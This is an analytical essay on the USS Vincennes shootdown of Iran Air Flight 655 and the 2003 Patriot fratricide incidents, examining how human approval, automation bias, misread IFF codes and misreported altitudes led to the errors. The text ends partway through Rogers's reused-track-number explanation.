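# Human approval in the USS Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, and what it implies for nuclear warning

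## The two air-defence systems and what human approval meant in them

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, and its captain believed that a fighter was coming to attack him. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, which the military calls fratricide. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, dates the loss of a British Tornado and its crew of two to 23 March, and the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 and its pilot to 2 April. On 25 March a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, whose pilot fired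 a missile at the radar without hurting anyone.

People who argue about automated weapons often cite the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns together. Bode and Watts (2021), for example, examine both in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how automation has eroded human control over air defence. A common argument is that a person had to approve each shot and did so even though the machine had misidentified the target, so requiring human approval does not guarantee much. The argument extends easily to nuclear warning, where officers have minutes to judge whether a missile alert is real before leaders decide how to respond.

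Human approval did not prevent the error on the Vincennes, but it is much less clear whether the crew was deferring to a machine when it made that error. In one of the Patriot shootdowns, nobody seems to have meant to approve the shot.

### From radar contact to missile launch

Most air-defence systems have the same few parts. A radar searches the sky and tracks what it finds, a command module with computers and operator consoles turns the radar data into a picture, and launchers hold the interceptor missiles or shells.

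The process starts when the radar detects something and the computer opens a track, which is a record of one detected object's number, position, course, speed and altitude. The radar on the Vincennes picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off, and the airliner became track 4131.

The crew then tries to identify the track. One tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Mode II codes are military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. Neither a civil code nor a failure to answer was enough to show whether an aircraft was hostile. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Iranian military aircraft in the Gulf had answered in every mode and sometimes flew along airline routes, and the Iranian F-4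 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 had not answered at all.

Two judgements follow, and accounts of these shootdowns tend to treat them as one. Identification determines who or what the track is, such as a friend, an enemy or an F-14 fighter. Classification sorts it by type of threat, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery tracking it. In a Patriot battery, the system classifies the object from radar data and the crew adds outside information and context. Both Patriot shootdowns in 2003 began when the software reported an enemy missile that did not exist.

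When several threats are on the screen, the command module ranks them by rules programmed in advance. People rank threats too, as Captain Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, did when he judged the gunboats the more immediate danger and gave them most of his attention.

The last step is the order to fire, which has to fall within the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may shoot. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the Stark's captain decided not to engage it. Washington then loosened the rules for ships in the Gulf and made clear to captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

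All this takes very little time. For a Patriot engagement, Bertuccelli allowed 20 seconds for radar and other sensors to detect a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify the track, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, and only the crew's step varies. These are a student's rough figures and deserve little weight, though they fit the short flight times he gives for Iraqi missiles, such as three to four minutes for the Al Samoud. The Vincennes faced a slower target and had about seven minutes between first detection and impact, but Rogers knew of a possible air threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

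### Who could fire

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to a ship's computers, displays and weapons. Its operators worked in the combat information centre, and the US Department of Defense inquiry lists seventeen positions on the main anti-air watch that morning. Most had a narrow job. The identification supervisor sent IFF queries and tried to identify each track. The tactical information coordinator reported on tracks over the ship's internal voice circuits. An officer with the call sign Golf Whiskey sat at the captain's left, listened to those reports and advised him on air threats.

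Rogers could see the tracks as symbols on large screens, but the screens could not show altitude in real time. Someone had to read it from the text on a console. Rogers did not normally use his own console, because he thought the operators were better trained to read one. He also ran the ship by "command by negation", in which subordinates act within their own areas and the commander steps in only to overrule them. He therefore relied largely on what others told him about an aircraft.

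Firing still took several deliberate acts. Rogers turned a firing key. The missile system supervisor asked for spoken confirmation of the order, got it, and pressed the button that authorised firing. Rogers had also sought agreement from Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force in the region from a flagship at Bahrain. He reported that an Iranian F-14 was closing on him and said he intended to engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed and told him to warn the aircraft first.

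That second approval added very little protection, because Less had no usable live data link to the ship and could not check the description he was approving. Rogers did more than rubber-stamp the decision to fire. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no emissions to suggest it was a fighter, and the ship fired when the airliner was ten miles away.

A Patriot battery has far fewer people between the radar and the launcher. The crew works in a van called the engagement control station. Bertuccelli, drawing on a newspaper interview, describes a tactical control officer who identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and a tactical control assistant who helps with track information and fires the missile. A tactical director at the battalion command post gives orders to several batteries. The Air Force has operational control over the Army's Patriot units,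 but when the Tornado appeared, a battery could fire in self-defence on its own authority.

How much authority a person has over firing depends on the system's mode. In semi-automatic mode, a person must order each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

### Consent and veto

Bertuccelli calls the semi-automatic arrangement management by consent and the automatic one management by exception. If the officer in the van is distracted, confused or slow, the missile is held back in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode. An officer who must consent needs a reason to think the target is hostile, while one who can only veto has to find a reason to think it is not, and must do so before the launch.

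On paper, consent is a much stronger form of control than a veto, but Bode and Watts point out that the gap can close in practice. Their five levels of human control run from a person who deliberates about a specific target before any attack down to a program that attacks with no human involvement. Approving a target that the program has selected is third, and a time-limited veto is fourth. They argue that at machine speed the approval turns into the veto, because the person only has time to let the system's choice stand or try to block it. Several of the short-range guns and missile systems in their catalogue take around six seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode, which seems too short for deliberation.

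*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a further problem with the Patriot's automatic mode, which is mostly all or nothing and gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way. The engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an early American defence against nuclear missiles, in which a person gave one go-ahead and the computer fought the rest of the battle. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. He had argued for caution about the automatic mode years before the war and is not a neutral witness, but his account of how the mode works does not depend on his opinion of it.

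In the F/A-18 shootdown, automatic mode turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before any missile launched. On 2 April a missile track appeared, and the tactical director, wanting to prepare for a shot, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But his batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the director either did not know about this setting or forgot it in the rush.

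A person approved the Vincennes shot, but the person whose order released the missile at the F/A-18 did not intend to release it, so it is wrong to say that a person approved every shot. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not terminated the F/A-18 engagement after the launch, so it faulted him for failing to use a veto. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's view to hindsight. For the Tornado, Hawley says that the rules permitted the battery to engage in self-defence. Bertuccelli noted in 2004 a belief that the 2003 shootdowns took place in automatic mode, but he offered no evidence for it, and Hawley's account confirms it only for the F/A-18.

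### Nominal control and automation bias

Two ideas do most of the work in explaining why a person might let a wrong shot through.

Nominal human control means that a person formally decides but lacks the time, information or training to go against the assessment they are given. American policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience officials declare the requirement met when there is little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Bode and Watts say that for control to be more than nominal, the operator must understand how the system picks its targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation outside, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. A person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding why, does not meet this test.

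Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Hawley uses a related term, "automation misuse", for unwarranted trust in and reliance on automation, and reports that it was a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns.

Nominal control and automation bias often occur together, but they are different faults and need different remedies. Nominal control is a fault in the arrangement, so even a sceptical officer can be stuck in it. Less, at Bahrain, could have doubted the report but had nothing to check it against. Automation bias is a fault in the person, and can affect someone who has a good display and time to read it. Better data links would help with nominal control but do little about automation bias. Neither idea covers a crew whose machine has the right answer while the people around it report a wrong one.

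### The doubt about the Vincennes

The Vincennes is difficult to compare with the Patriot because its crew may have had no machine identification to defer to. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the US Department of Defense inquiry in August 1988. He wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked", and that this was still a matter for human judgement. On this account, the crew, not Aegis, identified Flight 655 as an F-14.

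The ship's data tapes support Crowe, which matters because he had reasons to defend an expensive new system in its first real test. Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, found that the system had tracked the airliner correctly and recorded a Mode III code and no military one. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, also saw a Mode III code and a climbing aircraft. The inquiry said that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data for tactical information, he "might not have engaged".

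Crowe was less sure that better information would have saved the aircraft. He argued that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way in the few minutes he had. If Crowe is right, the rules and the shortage of time contributed more to the shootdown than anyone's misreading did. But if the inquiry's guess is better, a captain who deferred more to his computers would have been less likely to fire, which is the opposite of what the usual account implies.

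## How Flight 655 came to be labelled an F-14

Crowe pointed out that a person, not Aegis, identified the airliner, but this doesn't explain how a room of trained people settled on the same wrong identification in about three minutes. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense inquiry, reconstructed the flight from the ship's data tapes, logs and the crew's testimony. The flight lasted from 0647Z to 0654Z (universal time), or 10:17 to 10:24 in Iran. The tapes are very good evidence of what the computers held, but the F-14 label spread mostly by voice. Dotterway (1992) notes in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis that largely takes Rogers's side, that nobody had a recording of the ship's internal voice circuits. The account of what the crew said therefore depends on their memories, and Fogarty's team had to estimate some of the times.

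### What the crew expected

The crew had good reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military jets shared, and on 2 July another American warship had to warn one of the F-14s away. The F-4s that threatened American ships in April had also flown from Bandar Abbas. There had been intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the Vincennes had been firing at gunboats for four minutes when Flight 655 took off.

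Airliners were far more common in the region than F-14s. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. But of the 150 radio challenges that American ships in the Gulf force issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. So when a track worried a crew enough to challenge it, the aircraft had nearly always been military.

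The radar picture did little to correct this expectation. Operators on the Vincennes could not judge the size of a contact, so an Airbus looked the same as a fighter. Speed did not help much, because Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and an Airbus climbed at 350 to 370. No American ship detected radar emissions from the aircraft, but this did not rule out an F-14, which can fly with its radar off. The ships also failed to detect the weather radar that the airliner carried. The remaining evidence was the airline timetable, IFF and altitude.

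### "Unknown, assumed enemy"

When the ship's main radar picked up the aircraft at 0647Z, the main system recorded a transponder reply of Mode III-6760, the code that the tower at Bandar Abbas had assigned to Flight 655. As the aircraft crossed from land to water, an operator entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy", following an instruction that the Pentagon removed from the public version of the report.

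This entry is hard to call a mistake, since nobody aboard yet knew what the aircraft was. But it meant that the track would be treated as an enemy until someone produced evidence that it was harmless. Crowe reasoned the same way when he defended Rogers. He thought the captain was entitled to connect the aircraft with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and added that "the proof never came".

The airline timetable was the first chance to get that proof, and the identification supervisor checked it at his console when the track appeared. Less's command had first sent airline schedules to its ships only five days earlier. The list had Flight 655 leaving at 9:50, but it left at 10:17. Dotterway writes that the supervisor ruled the flight out because it was so late. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also blames the darkness of the combat information centre and the time difference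 between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. Iranian clocks were half an hour behind Dubai's, so on Dubai time the airliner left at 10:47, almost an hour after the listed departure. The two local times are easy to confuse, and Dotterway's own thesis puts the shootdown at 10:54 local time on one page and at 10:24 on others.

A match with the timetable could have suggested that the track was an airliner, but a mismatch proved very little, because the timetable did not show delays. The next civilian departure listed for that Sunday was at 12:40, so Flight 655 was the only listed airliner that the track could plausibly have been. The supervisor seems to have checked whether an airliner was due at that moment, when it would have been more useful to check whether the 9:50 flight had left yet. He had no quick way to find out. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil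 flying, later found that the Vincennes could not hear the airliner's conversations with air traffic controllers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*.

### The Mode II reading

At about 0650Z, with the aircraft some 34 miles away, the identification supervisor saw the code Mode II-1100 on a separate IFF console called the remote control indicator. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used this code. Almost everything else known about the track at that point fitted either a fighter or an airliner, so this reading strongly influenced the identification.

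The Mode II signal cannot have come from Flight 655. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, and the only code the data tapes recorded from the airliner was Mode III-6760.

Fogarty's team traced the probable error to a difference between the two ways of reading IFF. The main system ties every reply to a track number, but the remote control indicator does not always do so. When the operator selects a track, the console sets a range gate, the window of distance from which it displays replies. The gate does not move with the track, so the operator has to shift it by hand.

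The data showed that the supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew several miles towards the ship, but the gate stayed where it was. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could then have answered the ship's query, and the supervisor would have seen its code while he had Flight 655 selected.

The curve of the earth would normally stop a signal from an aircraft on the ground from reaching a ship that far away. But some layers of air bend radio waves back towards the surface, so that they follow it well past the horizon, an effect called ducting. Specialists at a military electronic warfare centre concluded from that morning's weather data that the Vincennes was operating in a strong duct that reached up to about 485 feet. The analysts at Dahlgren confirmed that the duct was letting the ship's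 main radar pick up objects at longer range.

This explanation is good but unproven. Fogarty's team could not say which aircraft had answered, and suggested a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the report before Crowe did, called ducting plausible but said that nobody could verify the source. Fogarty also suggested that operators might have misread a Mode I-11 code from a military aircraft that left Bandar Abbas at about the time the missiles launched. That aircraft took off about four minutes after the reading, so it may better explain what some operators later remembered than how the label began.

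An air controller and the anti-air warfare coordinator, who normally directed the air-defence team, also testified that they had seen Mode II-1100. Their testimony deserves some caution because the air controller and the identification supervisor also remembered a Mode III code of 6675, which Flight 655 never sent. Fogarty's team attributed this to faulty recall.

One person, the tactical information coordinator, ran the right check. After hearing the Mode II report, he queried the track again and got only a Mode III reply. He still believed it was an F-14, possibly because a missing military code proved nothing. This reasoning made the label very hard to remove, because a single Mode II reading counted as evidence of a fighter, but no number of later readings without one would have counted against it. Crowe thought that a Mode II indication was "only one piece in the puzzle".

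### From "possible F-14" to "Iranian F-14"

The identification supervisor recalled that he reported the code and a "possible F-14" to all stations over the ship's internal voice circuit. Crist quoted him as saying "Mode II-1100, breaks as F-14", without the word "possible". There is no recording, so it is impossible to know how tentative he sounded. Dotterway also describes static, garbled speech and low volume on the circuit. It was reserved for a few warfare coordinators, but many other operators were using it, and the crew had to switch between two circuits as the quality fell.

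Some of the crew thought they had heard about a fighter even earlier, around take-off. The tactical information coordinator remembered a report of a "possible F-4", and Golf Whiskey, Rogers's adviser on air threats, believed he had heard "F-14". If they were right, the Mode II reading confirmed a guess that was already circulating among the crew. They may also have misremembered when the later report came.

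At about 0650Z the label also went onto the large screens. The own-ship display assistant typed "F-14" as a tag on the track because, according to Dotterway, he had heard the report. Operators can attach a tag of up to 24 characters of free text to any track, so "Possible F-14" would have fitted. Instead, Rogers and his officers had a definite label in front of them, next to a position and course that the radar had measured.

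Golf Whiskey then radioed Less's flagship that an Iranian F-14 was inbound at 32 miles. Fogarty's team listed Less's reasons for agreeing to the engagement, the first being that the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14.

The change also shows in the ship's radio warnings. At 0649Z the Vincennes called an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" on the military distress frequency. By 0651Z it was calling an "Iranian fighter", and by 0652Z an "Iranian F-14". During those minutes, the operator on the civil distress frequency was still addressing an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft. An airline pilot who heard the warnings to a fighter or an F-14 would have had little reason to think they were meant for him.

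People became more certain of the F-14 label as it passed between them, even though nobody had added any evidence. Crist found that Golf Whiskey accepted the combined reports of the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator as confirming an F-14. But Fogarty's team concluded that the supervisor's report had convinced the tactical information coordinator, so the two reports were closer to one confirmation than two. Rogers then received the label from Golf Whiskey and from the tag on his screen, and Less received it from Golf Whiskey. Each of them could reasonably have thought that somebody else had checked it.

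The ship's arrangements for the Gulf made such a check less likely. Rogers had assigned his most trusted air-defence officer as Golf Whiskey, so the anti-air warfare coordinator was a much less experienced officer who acted largely as a console operator. Crist thought this removed a double check on reports from "Air Alley", the consoles where the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator sat. Golf Whiskey was passing reports on the air and surface situations to Less by radio, and Fogarty's team judged that this work made it harder for him to assess the aircraft's identity independently.

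The F-14 label persisted for hours after the aircraft was shot down. At 0719Z the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14, and a few minutes later Less's command confirmed the kill. By 1445Z the command was calling it a "probable F-14" and noting that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. Nearly two hours later, the ship's report still gave the Mode II code and the F-14 identification. Crowe's first public account included "electronic indications" of an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's later finding that there was no evidence of military transponder signals from the aircraft.

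### The people who saw an airliner

At about 0651Z an officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", the Navy's shorthand for commercial aircraft, to Rogers and Golf Whiskey. Dotterway identifies him as the combat information centre officer. Rogers had placed him behind the large screens to record events, where he could also see Golf Whiskey's console readout. The officer had been watching the track climb slowly through 8,000 to 9,000 feet.

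Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. It is unclear how seriously he took it, and the recorded reason he held fire at 20 miles is a different one. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification.

"Possible COMAIR" was as tentative as "possible F-14", and it was correct. It came about a minute later, after the F-14 tag was on the screen and Golf Whiskey had reported a fighter to Less. It seems that nobody tagged the contact as a possible airliner, reported that possibility to Less or was assigned to resolve it.

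The crew of the Sides had a similar disagreement. One of its operators queried the track, read a Mode III code and an altitude of 7,000 feet, and decided that it was a "Haj flight", the ships' nickname for the regular Iran Air service. He and a colleague recalled telling the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat information centre for the captain, but the officer did not recall hearing it. A couple of minutes later there was shouting in the centre about a commercial aircraft. Rogers told Dotterway that when the ship's air tracker tried to get the officer's attention, someone ordered him to shut up, but Rogers was not on the Sides and had a stake in the story.

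Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, judged the aircraft to be no threat, but for different reasons than his operators. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of emissions and past experience. He could have reached the same conclusion while believing that it was an F-14. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* says he learned only after the airliner had fallen that his own electronic specialists had correctly identified its commercial transponder. By then the wrong identification had spread on the Vincennes. Rogers said that nobody passed Carlson's assessment to him, even though he had taken tactical command of the Sides.

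The Sides broadcast one useful clue at 0653Z, when it challenged the aircraft on the civil distress frequency. The timeline lists that challenge with the code Mode III-6760. Civil aviation investigators found that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, and this was probably it. An operator on the Vincennes heard another ship make a challenge just as he was about to give the last warning. By then a Mode III code would probably not have changed anyone's mind.

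The comparison with the Sides shows that the available sensors were good enough for an ordinary operator to recognise an airliner. It is weaker evidence about what Rogers should have concluded from the information his officers gave him, though people often use it to show that his crew should have known better. Carlson judged the aircraft under easier conditions, because it was not flying at his ship and his crew was not in a gunfight. He was a harsh critic of the Vincennes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he wrote in 1989 that the ship was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressiveness.

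### Which steps were automatic

The computers did very little of the identifying. The main radar detected and tracked the aircraft, and the main system recorded its civil code. The Vincennes had first entered the aircraft as track 4474 and the Sides as 4131. When the ships' data link showed that both numbers belonged to the same object, Aegis automatically kept 4131 without alerting the operators. The change of number did not produce the F-14 label, though Rogers later blamed it for a false altitude report.

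The crew carried out the remaining steps. They entered "assumed enemy", checked the timetable and ruled out a scheduled flight, matched the Mode II code to the track, called it an F-14, typed the F-14 tag and sent the report to Less. The usual story of a crew deferring to its computer therefore does not fit very well.

The usual story is partly right. The identification supervisor believed what he saw on a display, and he does not seem to have questioned whether the reply came from the aircraft he had selected. This is at least a mild case of automation bias. But the console displayed a code, not an aircraft type or a warning of attack. The code was probably a genuine reply from a military aircraft, and the supervisor himself linked it to Flight 655.

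The console's design made his mistake easy to make. When he selected a moving track, the range gate did not follow it, so he had to remember to move the gate manually while his ship was in its first battle. A gate that automatically followed the selected track would probably have prevented the mistaken reading.

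## Why correct altitude readings did not stop the Vincennes from firing

The crew could have checked the F-14 label against whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. An airliner climbs after takeoff, while the crew interpreted a descent towards the ship as the start of an attack. Fogarty's team considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an unknown aircraft was not hostile, partly because the Navy had designed its other identification tools for the open ocean. Flight 655 climbed the whole time and the ship measured the climb correctly, but Rogers fired believing that the aircraft was descending towards him.

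### The tapes and the crew's memories

The Vincennes received the airliner's altitude from its own radar and from the airliner's transponder. Both readings rose steadily. The radar measured 13,500 feet at impact, and the last transponder reading, three seconds earlier, was 12,900 feet. The table compares figures from the tapes with what operators later told the US Department of Defense inquiry. Ranges are in nautical miles from the ship.

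| Time | Range | Recorded altitude and speed | What operators recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0649Z | 40 | 4,000 feet, 303 knots | 9,800 feet (Golf Whiskey) |
| 0650Z | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | 9,000 feet (identification supervisor) |
| 0651Z | 29 | 7,000 feet, 350 knots | 8,000 feet and descending (display assistant) |
| 0652Z | 20 | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Descending (missile system supervisor) |
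| 0653Z | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | 11,000 feet (tactical information coordinator); 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| 0654Z, launch | 10 | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, descending (identification supervisor) |
| 0654Z, impact | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | 7,000 feet (missile system supervisor) |

The operators remembered the aircraft as higher than it was early on and thousands of feet lower than it was at the end, so their recollections together describe a descent. Dotterway compared 18 of these recollections with the tapes and found errors of up to 7,000 feet, which tended to grow as the aircraft came closer. Reports that the aircraft was speeding up were correct, since an airliner accelerates as it climbs, but it never got near 445 knots.

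The analysts who read the tapes worked for the Navy, which had a motive to clear its equipment. In August 1988 Time magazine reported that some people in Washington suspected the Navy of leaking a "human error" finding to protect Aegis, on which its carrier groups depended. The suspicion was reasonable, but other evidence also indicates that the aircraft was climbing. The crew of the Sides saw it climb, and at about 0654Z the aircraft's pilot told Bandar Abbas that he was leaving 12,000 feet. Rogers doesn't dispute the climb, and his explanation of why his crew reported a descent depends on it.

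The public first heard the crew's account presented as data from Aegis. Time reported that shortly after the shootdown, Crowe announced that Aegis had tracked a hostile aircraft descending at 7,500 feet and 520 miles an hour. That speed is about 450 knots, so he seems to have attributed the crew's figures to Aegis. This probably helped spread the idea that Aegis had misled the crew.

Some of the low altitudes may have been real readings taken as the wreck fell. Fogarty's team found that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, and concluded that the air control supervisor was remembering this moment. Others who gave a similar figure may have been remembering it too. One man, who recalled the airliner at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, before the missiles hit, told investigators that he could not get the number out of his mind.

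But several operators heard reports of a descent before the launch, and Golf Whiskey passed those reports to Rogers, so the falling wreck can't explain them.

### Why Rogers never saw the climb

The large screens that Rogers watched gave him no live altitude, and he kept his own display set to the gunboats.

To find an altitude, an operator had to select the track and look at the character readout, a text panel on the console that also showed the track number, identity, position, course, speed, IFF codes, bearing and range, among other things. The inquiry's list of the panel's contents does not include whether the altitude was rising or falling, so an operator would have had to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one. Crowe and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, later visited a mock-up of the system, and Crowe left thinking that a captain needed a way to separate the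 crucial information from the rest.

The screens also made the aircraft's route look odder than it was. Flight 655 was about three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway, well inside it. But the screen in front of Golf Whiskey showed the airway as a single line, and Rogers counted the distance from the centre as a reason for suspicion.

Golf Whiskey had a readout directly in front of him. Crist wrote that a quick look at it would have shown the altitude increasing, but that Golf Whiskey did not try to check, even though the people reporting a descent were by then shouting. Golf Whiskey, who was also handling the radio to Less, testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt.

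Crist issued him a letter of censure for this. Crowe recommended withdrawing it because nobody in a battle can double-check every piece of data and senior officers have to rely on their subordinates. Carlucci agreed. In the same endorsement, Crowe wrote that Golf Whiskey or the anti-air warfare coordinator should clearly confirm an important report such as a descending altitude, especially as the captain nears firing. It is hard to see why that standard should apply to later crews but not to this one.

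People on the ship were also speaking the correct altitudes aloud. The radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 0649Z, 7,000 at 0651Z, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 0652Z, all of which matched the computer. In the minute of the launch, the ship was still reporting 12,500 feet. Some operators were reading out rising altitudes while others reported a dive, and nobody seems to have noticed the contradiction.

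The internal voice circuits made this harder to notice. The tactical information coordinator was fitting his reports into gaps on an overloaded circuit. On a different circuit, another operator announced that "the contact" was losing height but gave no track number, and a man who would normally have heard the report did not recall it. Carlucci told reporters that exercises could not reproduce the number of voices coming over the earphones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. He also described flickering lights, gunfire and objects falling off shelves as the ship turned hard to bring its working gun to bear.

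### How much time he had

Accounts of the shootdown give several figures for the time available, and they measure different intervals. Fogarty's team counted seven minutes and eight seconds from first detection to impact. Crist gave seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. His figure is slightly too long, because the airliner flew about two miles between launch and impact, which took about 19 seconds.

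Rogers had much less time. The inquiry put the period from his first awareness of a threat to his decision at three minutes and 40 seconds, Crist at about four minutes, and Crowe at under five. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles.

The false altitude reports had even less time to influence Rogers. According to Crowe, the altitudes Rogers received were correct until 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and he gave the firing order at 0654:05Z. Crowe put the gap between the first report of a descent and the decision at 20 to 30 seconds. But according to Crist, Golf Whiskey told Rogers about a rapid descent at some point in the last minute and 40 seconds, and a few operators remembered a descent from 20 miles or further out. Nobody can settle the difference because there is no recording of the voice circuits.

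The timing of the descent report matters because a captain who hears of a dive 20 seconds before firing has probably almost made up his mind. Crowe thought the report probably did not decide the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Rogers testified that the report was one piece of information among many, and Carlucci said the crew's errors were "not crucial" to the decision. Crist, however, thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive.

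Rogers's decision to hold fire at 20 miles, although Golf Whiskey had asked to engage, gives Crist's view some support. Rogers was evidently still open to evidence that the aircraft was harmless. A report that it was passing 12,000 feet and still climbing would have been such evidence, though he would have had to weigh it against the fact that the aircraft was closing at more than six miles a minute and not answering anyone.

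### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony disagreed so badly with the tapes. Drawing on their advice, his team suggested that the tactical information coordinator, the main source of the descent reports, had shown "scenario fulfilment", meaning that he fitted incoming data to the story he expected and rejected what contradicted it. The team thought that once the Mode II report had convinced him the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack.

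Crist accepted this as the most reasonable explanation. The coordinator's own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing, so Crist concluded that the coordinator could not have been reporting what it showed. The coordinator testified that he spoke at every opening on the circuit because he feared that the gunboat fight was making people forget the aircraft. He also regarded the anti-air warfare coordinator as inexperienced and weak. Others accepted what he said, and Fogarty's team thought he had begun to act as the leader himself.

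The conditions for such a mistake were present. The crew had never been in combat before that morning. The ship had left for the Gulf on five days' notice and missed two of the usual preparatory exercises, though it did other training on the way. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had complained that operational tests of Aegis did not put crews under realistic stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*.

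Scenario fulfilment explains quite well why people believed the aircraft was diving, but much less well where the idea of a dive came from. The coordinator had believed the aircraft was an F-14 since about 0650Z, yet the altitude he remembered at 15 miles, 11,000 feet, was correct. He had therefore held that belief for three minutes without misreading the altitude. Something else must have changed in the last few seconds. It may have been the strain of an imminent launch, but that is only a guess.

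Fogarty's team also suggested that the coordinator may have mixed up range and altitude on his readout, or called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes. Crist wrote that the coordinator was reporting a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. Miles counted down as eleven, ten, nine would sound the same to someone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away.

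This mix-up fits the last half-minute better than any other explanation, although Fogarty's team called it only "entirely possible". It does not explain why some operators remembered a descent at 20 miles, or why others remembered a speed of about 450 knots.

### Five people at five consoles

Rogers never accepted that stress explained the reports. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), a study of how investigators piece together such events, says he asked the Navy's medical team how five people at five separate consoles could all have mistakenly described the aircraft as descending. According to Rogers's book, *Storm Center*, the team's draft report called this "highly implausible" for experienced operators with time to look at their displays.

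This seems to contradict the medical advice that Fogarty used. Roberts attributes both to the same team, but she also says that team left on 7 August after three days with the crew, and Fogarty had already signed his report on 28 July. There may have been two visits, or two teams with different questions. Five psychologists who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association in October 1988 supported the stress explanation. They blamed predictable failures of judgement under pressure, made worse by complex technology. They had read the official reports but, unlike the Navy's team, had not visited the ship.

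The objection holds only if the five made their mistakes independently. They had separate screens, but many of them shared voice circuits, and the coordinator was shouting on one circuit. Crowe counted three others who supported the coordinator and noted that they might not have reached their conclusion on their own. If they heard him and later remembered seeing a descent, only one original error needs explaining, and the altitudes they remembered could have come from the falling wreck.

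### The reused track number

Rogers offers an explanation that does not require anyone to have misperceived the data. When Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the old number became available for another aircraft.

In the account Rogers gave Dotterway, the destroyer USS Spruance happened to assign track number 4474 to an A-6, an American attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A British warship, HMS Manchester, then joined the Vincennes's data link and brought the A-6's track with it. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen. He got the readings for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, and reported them.

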